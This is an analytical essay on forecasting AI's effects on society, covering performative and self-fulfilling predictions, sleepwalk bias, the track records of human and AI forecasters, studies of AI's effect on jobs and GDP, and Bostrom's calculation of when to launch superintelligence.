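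Many forecasts fulfil themselves only partly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes this with a simple formula:

new probability = α*f* + (1 − α)*p*₀

Here *f* is the published forecast, *p*₀ is the probability without it, and α is the forecast's influence. Suppose AGI by 2030 has a 40% chance without a forecast, and α is 0.5. Publishing a forecast of 80% then raises the chance to 60%, so the forecast is 20 percentage points too high, instead of the 40 it would have been if unpublished.

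### The forecast that comes true

Now suppose that *f* is the published risk of a serious AI accident, and that people take more precautions when it is higher:

true risk = 0.6 − 0.5*f*

A forecaster who expects no precautions announces a 60% risk, which alarms people enough to cut the risk to 30%. If the forecaster announces 30% the next year, people relax and the risk rises to 45%. The only forecast that comes true is the announced risk *f* that satisfies *f* = 0.6 − 0.5*f*, which is 0.6/1.5, or 40%.

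If a forecaster always announces the previous year's true risk, the forecasts will converge on 40%. They are 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and the distance from 40% halves each time.

Computer scientists call this problem *performative prediction*. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that appear after people respond to it. The 40% forecast is stable in this sense. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the fastest road, which then jams.

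In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe in *Performative Prediction* (2023). A stable forecast, one that matches the outcome it produces, exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, a continuous response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. That line must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

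More than one forecast may prove accurate once people react to it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under their formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to account for readers' reactions, a forecast that starts just below 60% falls to 10%, and one that starts just above rises to 90%. Races between AI developers can work the same way, because a developer who expects the others to show restraint has less reason to rush.

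There is only one stable forecast, and repeated forecasting converges on it, if changing the forecast always changes the outcome by a smaller amount, with some margin. In the accident example, the outcome moves by half as much. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general condition for a model that someone keeps retraining:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data shift when the model changes. The constant γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upward around its best setting, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of that error. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability graded by squared error, β and γ are equal, so this factor is just ε, the steepness of the response, which gives the halving above.

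If people react more strongly, forecasts can swing wildly. Suppose the true risk is 1 − 1.5*f*, where *f* is the forecast, or zero where that is negative. The stable forecast is still 40%, but a forecaster who starts at 50% and moves to the latest outcome each time goes to 25%, 62.5%, 6% and 91%, then alternates between 0% and 100% indefinitely. In this case, moving only halfway towards the latest outcome makes the forecasts converge on 40%, starting with 50%, 37.5% and 40.6%.

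This theory applies better to some AI forecasts than to others. It assumes that the same forecast always produces the same response, but precautions often stay in place after the alarm has passed. Forecasts also need repetition to converge, so forecasters can learn from yearly cybercrime losses but not from a catastrophe that happens once. For such risks they would have to estimate the response in advance, for example by asking a panel what the risk would be if the published figure were 20%, 40% or 60%.

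Real responses to forecasts may also be discontinuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some authors find continuous reactions so unrealistic that they think the 1954 result rarely applies. Suppose a regulator bans a system whenever the published risk is at least 50%, and a ban cuts the true risk from 60% to 10%. No published forecast can then be correct, because the true risk is 60% after any forecast below 50% and 10% after any other forecast.

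In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that forecasters can still be right on average if they randomise. In the ban example, they could announce 50% about 22% of the time and 49% otherwise. The average forecast and the average risk would then both be about 49%. But the forecasts would be almost useless, since the true risk is 60% whenever they announce 49% and 10% whenever they announce 50%. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass much stricter tests than being right on average and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

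### When accuracy does harm

A stable forecast isn't necessarily the best one to publish. In the accident example, announcing 40% is accurate, but announcing 100% would cut the risk to 10%. Safety advocates might therefore be tempted to exaggerate. That would work only until people noticed and discounted the forecasts, which would change the formula. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, warns that people quickly lose trust once predictions repeatedly fail.

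Paying forecasters for accuracy can make matters worse. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In the bank example, a newspaper that reports a 10% chance of a run has an expected score of 0.09, where lower is better. If it announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected score improves to 0.054. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore announce a run, which would probably cause one.

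Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward an unstable forecast, even when exactly one stable forecast exists. They also find that prediction markets lead to stable or nearly stable forecasts. This makes market forecasts more honest, but a market could still settle on 90% if that forecast is also stable.

### Moore's Law and *AI 2027*

Sarma and colleagues treat AGI forecasts as an influence on AGI development. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make AGI seem urgent to regulators, which may speed up development. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent, which may slow it down. Either kind may also prompt regulation that changes development in unintended ways.

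Sarma and colleagues' main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The American semiconductor industry built its technology road maps around it, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match its pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think shared AGI timelines could similarly help people coordinate safety research and regulation. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated, which makes agreement among them weaker evidence than it looks.

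The best-known recent case is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. Its authors write in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling effect, but that they themselves "emphatically are not doing this" and hope the scenario doesn't happen.

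Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, objects in the podcast *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that the smooth narrative makes the outcome seem inevitable and doesn't show readers where they could change it. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety found it discouraging. Huang says Kokotajlo replied that the authors didn't expect to influence events that much, and that policy recommendations would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default.

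The footnote makes the authors' intentions clear, but a forecast can help bring about what it predicts even if its authors don't want it to. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks. Some of them may have decided to race harder and others to push for a slowdown, but nobody has measured which effect was larger.

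### Do forecasters expect people to sleepwalk?

Stefan Schubert argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avert a disaster. He calls this *sleepwalk bias* and suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. Forecasters also confuse predictions (what they would bet on) with warnings (what they expect if nobody acts).

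Schubert's examples include Marx, predicted environmental disasters and shortages, and Y2K, the date fault that threatened computers in the year 2000. Commenters on the post answered with disasters that people failed to prevent. Neither list is strong evidence:

| Case | What it seems to show | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Marx's prediction of revolution | Ruling classes acted to avert it | Revolutions did happen in some countries |
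| Y2K | Programmers fixed the fault in time | Countries that prepared much less also had few problems |
| Running out of food or oil | People found ways to produce more | Malthus's warning about food was conditional on unlimited population growth |
| First World War | Diplomats had a month and failed | Some governments were willing to fight |
| *Titanic* | Lifeboats left partly empty | A failure to act doesn't show what anyone had forecast |
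| 2008 financial crisis | Traders trusted the authorities to prevent it | The danger was hard to see |

The last three cases show that people sometimes fail to respond to a coming disaster, which Schubert accepts. They count against sleepwalk bias only if they also show that forecasters expected a response that never came, and the financial crisis comes closest to showing this.

The way people choose cases can also bias their conclusions. Imagine 100 serious warnings, of which 50 lead people to avert a disaster, 30 are false alarms and 20 come true. Someone who collects failed predictions finds 80 cases and may credit human effort with all of them. Starting from famous disasters instead yields only the 20 warnings that came true, which leads to the conclusion that people never act on warnings. A fair test would list warnings as people make them, along with the response each forecaster expected.

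*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes two errors of this kind that its author made. The author expected a bigger difference between countries with and without COVID-19 lockdowns, because the forecast left out people who stayed at home voluntarily once hospitals filled up. The author also failed to foresee how much ChatGPT would increase concern about AI risk. Schubert sees sleepwalk bias in both. These cases are better evidence because they concern what a forecaster really expected, but they come from one person who chose which mistakes to report.

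Matthew Barnett made a similar argument about AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He cited President Biden's executive order on AI safety as a clear sign that society would take the risks seriously. President Trump later revoked that order, so a forecaster who corrects for sleepwalk bias also has to estimate how long a response will last.

One forecast still being tested is the AI Futures Project's prediction that only 4% of Americans will name AI in 2027 when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem, even if AI can hack autonomously by then. The group reasoned that the most alarming capabilities would stay secret and that the poll's results are hard to shift. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reported that 29% named government and 20% immigration in February 2026. A figure for AI much higher than 4% would suggest that the group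 had underestimated the public's reaction, though it would not mean that the problem was close to being solved.

Schubert's list of exceptions limits how far the idea applies to AI. People are more likely to sleepwalk when a disaster arrives fast, is hard to observe or seems less pressing than other concerns, when rivals would have to cooperate, or when the problem is technically harder than it looked. A sudden loss of control over an AI system could meet all of these conditions. Rising cybercrime and job losses are slower and easier to see, so there is a better case for expecting people to respond to them more strongly than current trends suggest. But if forecasters reassure people that society will cope, fewer people may act, as in the accident example, where announcing a risk of 20% leads to an actual risk of 50%.

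### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised predicting a new policy's effects from relations estimated under an old one. People's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect, so changing the policy can change those relations. For example, high inflation used to go with low unemployment, partly because workers did not expect it. If a government raised inflation on purpose, workers would come to expect it and demand higher wages, and the extra jobs would disappear. Perdomo regards this as the same underlying problem as performative prediction.

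Adoption models are vulnerable to this problem. Suppose a government subsidises AI tools for one year, and the share of firms using them rises by 8 percentage points, but 5 of those points come from firms that bought early to get the subsidy. A forecaster who fits a model to that year will predict an 8-point rise from a permanent subsidy, but the real effect would be 3 points, because firms would have no reason to hurry. The Bass model is vulnerable too, because its estimates for ChatGPT come from years when access was mostly free and lightly regulated. If governments made users liable for AI's mistakes, both the strength of imitation and the ceiling on adoption could fall.

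In the funding model, the exponent λ describes how much extra safety spending speeds up safety progress. An estimate of λ based on years of short-term grants could be too low if a government promises ten years of funding, because more researchers would then risk changing fields. If λ rose from 0.5 to 0.8, doubling the budget would speed up progress by 74% instead of 41%. But developers who expected safer systems might plan to deploy them sooner, which would cancel some of the benefit.

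Earlier forecasts can also distort the data. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (2026) warns against treating records that forecasts have already influenced as independent evidence. If firms bought AI tools in 2025 because forecasters said their competitors would, the sales figures partly reflect those forecasts. Using the figures to confirm the forecasts would then count the same opinion twice.

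Relations estimated from past data can still be useful despite Lucas's argument. Small policy changes may barely alter behaviour, and forecasters can check this by comparing estimates from places with different rules. If imitation is about as strong in countries with strict rules as in those with lenient ones, the Bass model is safer to use after a new law. A more ambitious remedy is to model people's decisions directly, but simulations haven't yet got the decision rules right.

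### What to publish

One option is to publish the probability of the event if nobody responds, which is 60% in the accident example. *Save 2050* recommends wording such as "if no action is taken", with several scenarios side by side so that no single future looks inevitable. People's response can't make this kind of forecast wrong, but nobody can score it either, because somebody nearly always acts. Schubert adds that it may not persuade people, since they know that somebody will act. An unconditional prediction of disaster may be more effective, which gives forecasters another reason to blur the difference between conditional and unconditional forecasts.

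Forecasts conditional on particular actions are usually more useful, and they are the best choice for most public forecasting about AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers who are given a 20% chance of some event learn little about whether they can change it. A forecaster could publish a risk of 50% if companies release a system now and 20% if they first fix the faults that outside auditors find. Readers may choose differently after seeing these figures, but the risk under each option can stay the same, so the forecast can remain true whatever they decide. This works only if the options cover the responses that matter and the figures describe what each action would cause.

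Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that private forecasts have no effect on events. That is true if nobody reads the forecast, but a company's safety team will act on a forecast that only it has seen, and the public can't tell whether managers ignored that forecast. Secrecy is more useful for testing forecasters. They can deposit their overall forecasts with a third party and publish them after the deadline, while publishing their conditional forecasts immediately. If a sealed forecast contains an urgent warning, though, people need to hear it in time to act.

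Somebody should record what people do in response to each published forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate, then give those students extra help. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong, and a scorer who doesn't know about the help will blame the forecaster.

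## Checking the forecasts against what happened

Some forecasts of social change, technology and policy have reached their deadlines, so researchers can score them against what happened. But AI's net effect also depends on what would have happened without it, which researchers can only estimate indirectly.

### Social scientists against simple rules

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested whether experts can predict how a society changes. In May 2020, 86 teams of researchers received about three years of monthly American data on 12 measures. These covered support for the two main parties, political polarization, life satisfaction, positive and negative feeling on social media, and several kinds of racial and gender bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast, about four on average, and predicted their monthly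 values for the next year. In November, 120 teams, including 34 new ones, forecast the following six months.

In the first round, the organisers also gave the data to 802 members of the public. In both rounds, they compared the scientists' forecasts with those from three simple rules. One used the average of past values, another added typical past changes to the latest value, and the third extended a straight line.

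In the first round, the scientists beat all three rules on only one of 12 measures, explicit bias about women and careers. They were more accurate than the public on four of the 12. In the second round, they beat all three rules on five measures, but their forecasts of political polarization had about twice the error of the straight line.

Teams forecast more accurately if they were interdisciplinary, used historical data, kept their statistical models simple, had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before. Confidence did not predict accuracy, and teams that considered counterfactuals or the course of the pandemic were no more accurate than others. The team characteristics and methods that the organisers studied explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far less than the choice of measure did.

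The timing of the errors is more worrying for anyone forecasting the response to AI, because the teams were least accurate just after the shock of COVID-19. Forecasts usually get worse further ahead, but the average error fell from 3.16 times the typical pre-pandemic monthly change in the first six months to 2.59 times in the next six. This happened because many measures moved sharply when the pandemic arrived and then drifted back, while the teams had mostly assumed that the latest figures would persist.

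New data made the forecasts more accurate. Among teams that took part in both rounds, the average error for November 2020 to April 2021 fell from 2.54 in their May forecasts to 1.99 in their autumn ones. Having taken part in the first round seems to have helped little, because new teams did just as well as those revising earlier forecasts.

The forecasts covered one country in one very unusual year, and some of the measures were rough, such as life satisfaction, which the organisers estimated from Twitter posts. Still, party support and public attitudes are part of how society responds to AI, and an expert's forecast of them should be more accurate than a straight-line extrapolation before anyone relies on it.

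### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. Four of the 38 concerned AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

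| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI but overestimated green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50.

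Two disappointing technologies are weak evidence that forecasters generally expect inventions too late and their use too early, and the AI investment forecasts covered earlier are a counterexample because they were too low. Still, carbon capture resembles the later stages of AI's path into society more than a maths test does, because it depends on subsidies, permits and construction.

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though not enough to beat the trend rule. The choice of questions helped the rules, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change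 slowly.

The correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk was close to zero, so the tournament's designers could not use accuracy to judge whose long-term risk forecasts to trust, as they had hoped to. If one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 10%, we can't use their track records so far to choose between the two figures.

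Large crowds have a better record on more ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened. For example, roughly 30% of the events given a 30% chance occurred. But forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

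### Have forecasters kept underestimating AI?

The median forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of AI solving one that year. By the end of November it had solved two, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. In LEAP's fourth wave, the median forecast for AI's score on hard programming problems in 2026 was 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was less than half the score forecast for 2030, which a model soon reached.

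These misses are correlated. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasters will underestimate its progress in mathematics, programming and reading all at once, so a long list of errors may reflect a single mistake. Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten therefore expect forecasts to be better in future. Others think good forecasters' usual method, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, works badly for AI.

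Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives some support to the first view. It finds that the median forecasts were about right on two AI tests and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they were 20 percentage points too low, partly because respondents didn't extend the existing trend. People seem able to predict AI a year ahead when they take recent progress into account. Errors have been larger over longer periods and for achievements without a trend to extend.

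Far fewer forecasts of society's collective response can be scored so far. LEAP's main forecasts of adoption and policy are for 2027 and later. Of the forecasts covered earlier, the one for private AI investment was too low, and it is too soon to judge the one for AI use at work. There is no comparable record yet for how quickly governments react to dangerous systems, which the earlier calculation of net effect depended on.

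### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now produce such forecasts themselves. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measures how well they do this, using a continually updated set of questions about future events, whose answers can't be in any model's training data. At first, expert forecasters clearly beat the best models.

By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the overall ForecastBench score comes from questions about data series, such as share prices or economic statistics, and half from questions on prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events. AI caught up on the data series questions in May. In July a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the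 superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

The evidence on human forecasters in this comparison is limited. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different ones, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. *The Copier Line* notes that the superforecasters were scored on 57 resolved platform questions, compared with 521 questions about data series. The two halves count equally, so each platform question has about nine times the weight of a data question.

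*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, calls this a race against people who left the track two years ago. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without the teams that usually improve their forecasts. It also points out that some models copy market prices. When the test included these prices in the prompt, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Copying works well where a good market exists, but most questions about society's response to AGI have no such market.

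The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids several of these problems. It gives the same new questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI "bots", and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

A negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the best ten bots, chosen on separate questions, scored −20.0 as a team, which is like giving 41% to an outcome that the professionals gave 50%. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the gap shrank to −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a gap of −0.26 by summer, which is like giving 49.9% instead of 50%. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. However, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the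 summer.

### Can AI predict how people will behave?

AI's advantage is clearest where there are long data series. In Metaculus's spring results, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions (+3.5) but worse on yes-or-no (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0). The samples were small, with just nine multiple-choice questions, so the pattern is only suggestive.

AI now appears to forecast political and social events over a few months about as well as skilled people do. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. One question was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data-centre development, a small example of a collective response to AI. The humans who enter the cup aren't necessarily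 the best in the world, and a single tournament involves a good deal of luck.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who wrote a year earlier that AI couldn't compete on social and political questions. The forecaster now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen and thinks judgement matters less than it seemed. People often use it because they lack time for the full analysis, whereas Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

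That advantage depends on having relevant material to read. There are draft laws, earlier votes and local news to consult for a question about data-centre rules, but little except opinion on how voters would react to AGI, and much of that is already in the models' training data. The cup's questions also resolve within four months, and nobody has yet tested good AI forecasters over periods of years.

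The ability to answer conditional questions also matters for estimating a net effect. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these about a year ago, and Astral Codex Ten reports that AI did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed there expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters.

AI could have an advantage in separating causes from coincidences, because this requires many extra questions about other factors, such as regulation. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for any human panel to consider but easy for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

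AI systems, too, are weak at forecasting AI itself. Experts at the institute say that telling a system to assume fast AI progress before asking it about society doesn't fix this, because the system raises all of its AI-related estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

### Estimating the world without AI

No tournament can score a forecast of a world that never happened. Economists can sometimes estimate that world afterwards by finding people or places that a change did not reach. The simplest method is *difference-in-differences*:

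effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group).

Suppose one state subsidises an AI system for every office in 2023 and two neighbouring states don't. These are invented numbers of young office workers, in thousands:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the subsidy | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| State B | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| State C | 80 | 84 | 90 |
| Synthetic state (¾ B + ¼ C) | 65 | 66 | 66 |

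The subsidising state lost 2,000 jobs after 2022. State B also lost 2,000, so the estimated effect of the subsidy is zero when B is the comparison. State C gained 6,000, so the estimated effect is a loss of 8,000 jobs when C is the comparison. Each estimate assumes *parallel trends*: without the subsidy, the two states would have changed by the same amount. This assumption is doubtful for both comparisons, because between 2021 and 2022 the subsidising state gained 1,000 jobs, while B gained none and C gained 4,000.

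A *synthetic control* is a weighted mixture of comparison groups, chosen to match the affected group before the change. Here, three quarters of B plus one quarter of C matches the affected group in both earlier years. The mixture stays at 66,000 in 2024, so the estimated effect is a loss of 2,000 jobs. Matching only two years is a weak test, and real studies use longer histories and more places. Researchers also apply the method to places that had no subsidy. If they find gaps of 2,000 jobs there too, the result could easily be due to chance.

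Both methods need a comparison group that AI hasn't affected, which is hard to find. ChatGPT became available in most of the world within months, so researchers usually compare people whose work is more exposed to AI with people whose work is less exposed. That comparison can't detect anything AI does to both groups equally. It can also count the same person twice. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 young people, and AI leads six of them to move from the exposed occupation to the other. The exposed occupation now employs 94 and the other 106, a relative fall of 11%, although nobody is out of work.

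### Three answers about jobs

Three studies from 2025 looked for AI's effect on employment and seemed to disagree:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* | Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed occupations | Employment fell 13% in relative terms |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* | Danish workers whose employers did or didn't encourage chatbots | No effect on earnings or hours; effects above 1% ruled out |
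| Gimbel and colleagues, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* | The American mix of occupations after ChatGPT and after earlier technologies | No discernible disruption |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare occupations within the same firm, so a bad year for the whole firm doesn't affect the estimate. Older workers in the same exposed occupations kept their jobs, and the falls in young workers' employment were concentrated where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. This is what we would expect if AI were replacing the tasks that firms give to beginners.

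But in late 2022, interest rates were also rising sharply and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they excluded technology firms, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Even without AI, a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring receptionists.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked their answers to official earnings records. Chatbots were already common, but users saved only about 3% of their time on average, and their pay reflected little of that saving. Some employers encouraged chatbots and others didn't, and comparing workers across these employers is closer to an experiment than comparing different occupations, such as programmers and receptionists.

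It also measures something different, the earnings and hours of existing staff, which may not change if firms stop hiring graduates. And if firms that encourage chatbots and firms that don't both hire fewer graduates because they expect AI to do the work soon, comparing them will show no effect. Danish firms may also adjust at a different speed from American ones.

Gimbel and colleagues measured how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release, using the same dissimilarity index that measured segregation in the Chicago simulation. The mix had changed only slightly faster than it did after the internet arrived, and some of the change had begun before ChatGPT. An index for the whole economy can easily miss a problem confined to beginners. If 2% of all workers are young workers in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall in their employment removes about 0.26% of all jobs.

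All three results can be true. By 2025, AI had probably reduced hiring of young people in some American occupations, by an uncertain amount, and done little to total employment or to the pay of people already in work. The result for young workers deserves attention as an early sign, but a forecast of mass unemployment based on it would have to assume that experienced workers will also lose work, which they had not done by 2025. All three studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do far longer tasks unaided.

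### What AI has added to GDP

Jason Furman, an American economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%, or roughly $190 billion a year. Furman describes the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

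The estimate looks small beside the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026, which equals more than 2% of American GDP. Some of that spending will go to projects in other countries. Most of the money for data centres buys imports, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $70 on imported chips, the direct addition to GDP is $30.

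These figures also don't measure AI's benefits. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it, and the stock market's contribution depends on investors' hopes for the future. In a net-effect calculation, construction is mostly a cost that people accept for what the system will do later. Furman's remark about productivity is therefore the better guide to what AI itself has contributed so far. GDP also leaves out other benefits, such as free chatbot use, and most of the harms.

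### Applying the record to a far stronger system

The simple rules that beat so many experts should be the starting point for forecasting life satisfaction, party support and similar measures in the first months after deployment. A forecaster who expects a large change should explain what will cause it. But the rules did well partly because the world mostly carried on as before, and a system that transforms society would by definition end many trends. It wouldn't be enough to simply turn to experts then, because in the first round of the Forecasting Collaborative, early in the pandemic, they also relied too heavily on the recent past.

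Forecasters cut their error by about a fifth once they had six months of data from the new conditions. That favours releasing a powerful system in stages and asking for new forecasts after each one. A staged release can also provide the missing comparison group. If a developer chose at random which hospitals got a medical system first, researchers could compare them with the hospitals still waiting, without assuming parallel trends. Delays to AI releases in the EU and the UK already allow rougher comparisons with the United States, though a gap of a few weeks is too short to measure much.

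Comparing hospitals that have an AI system with hospitals still waiting for it works for effects that appear quickly and stay where the system is, such as fewer missed diagnoses. It fails when effects spread to the waiting hospitals, as those of a cyberattack or a price change can. A global catastrophe would reach everyone, and nobody could use the data afterwards. Staged release would therefore improve estimates of the benefits much more than estimates of the worst risks, and successful early stages could make a system look safer than it is.

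## Calculating when to deploy

Even a developer who releases a system in stages has to choose when to start. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people it might have saved die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates the best date for launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The paper compares a launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people already die every day. It counts only the interests of people alive today.

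### Never or now

The simplest version offers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that gives everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07%, which implies about 1,400 more years of life. If the launch kills everybody with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

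(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is yearly mortality before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is yearly mortality after a successful one (1/1,400), and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The 97% limit is less informative than it looks because it compares a launch with never having the technology, the baseline that tends to favour deployment most. It also depends on the huge gain in lifespan. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. LEAP's experts expect nothing close to 1,400 years even if AI progress is rapid, so the smaller gain is worth taking seriously.

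### When waiting stops paying

Usually the more realistic choice is between now and later. Suppose the risk of catastrophe, *p*, falls by a proportion *g* each year. In continuous time this is a rate of *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10% a year gives *r* = 0.105. Waiting then changes the average person's expected years of life in three ways, measured per year of delay:

- Safety research removes *rp* of risk, which is worth 1,400*rp* years.
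- People live through the extra year, which is worth 1 year.
- A share *m*₀ of people die before the launch, and each loses a (1 − *p*) chance of 1,400 years.

Waiting stops paying when the gains equal the loss. Dividing everything by 1,400 gives

*rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*),

so the risk at which to launch is

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀).

If today's risk, *p*₀, is below *p*\*, the rule is to launch now. Otherwise the wait is ln(*p*₀/*p*\*)/*r* years, which matches the formula in Bostrom's appendix. The table uses *p*₀ = 50%.

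| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch | Best wait | Life expectancy today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | None | 700 years |
| 5% | 31.8% | 8.8 years | 774 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 910 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 7.3 years | 1,059 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,231 years |

(Putting *g* in place of *r* is a common shortcut, and gives waits of 8.7, 9.5 and 7.7 years for the middle three rows.)

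The wait is never longer than about 9.6 years in this example. If safety improves quickly, the work is soon done. If it improves by less than 2.3% a year, waiting saves fewer people than it costs, and the rule says to launch at a 50% risk of killing everyone. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the risk at which to launch. With progress of 10% a year, the wait is about eight months from a starting risk of 20% and 13.8 years from 80%. (One entry in Bostrom's table looks like a slip. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

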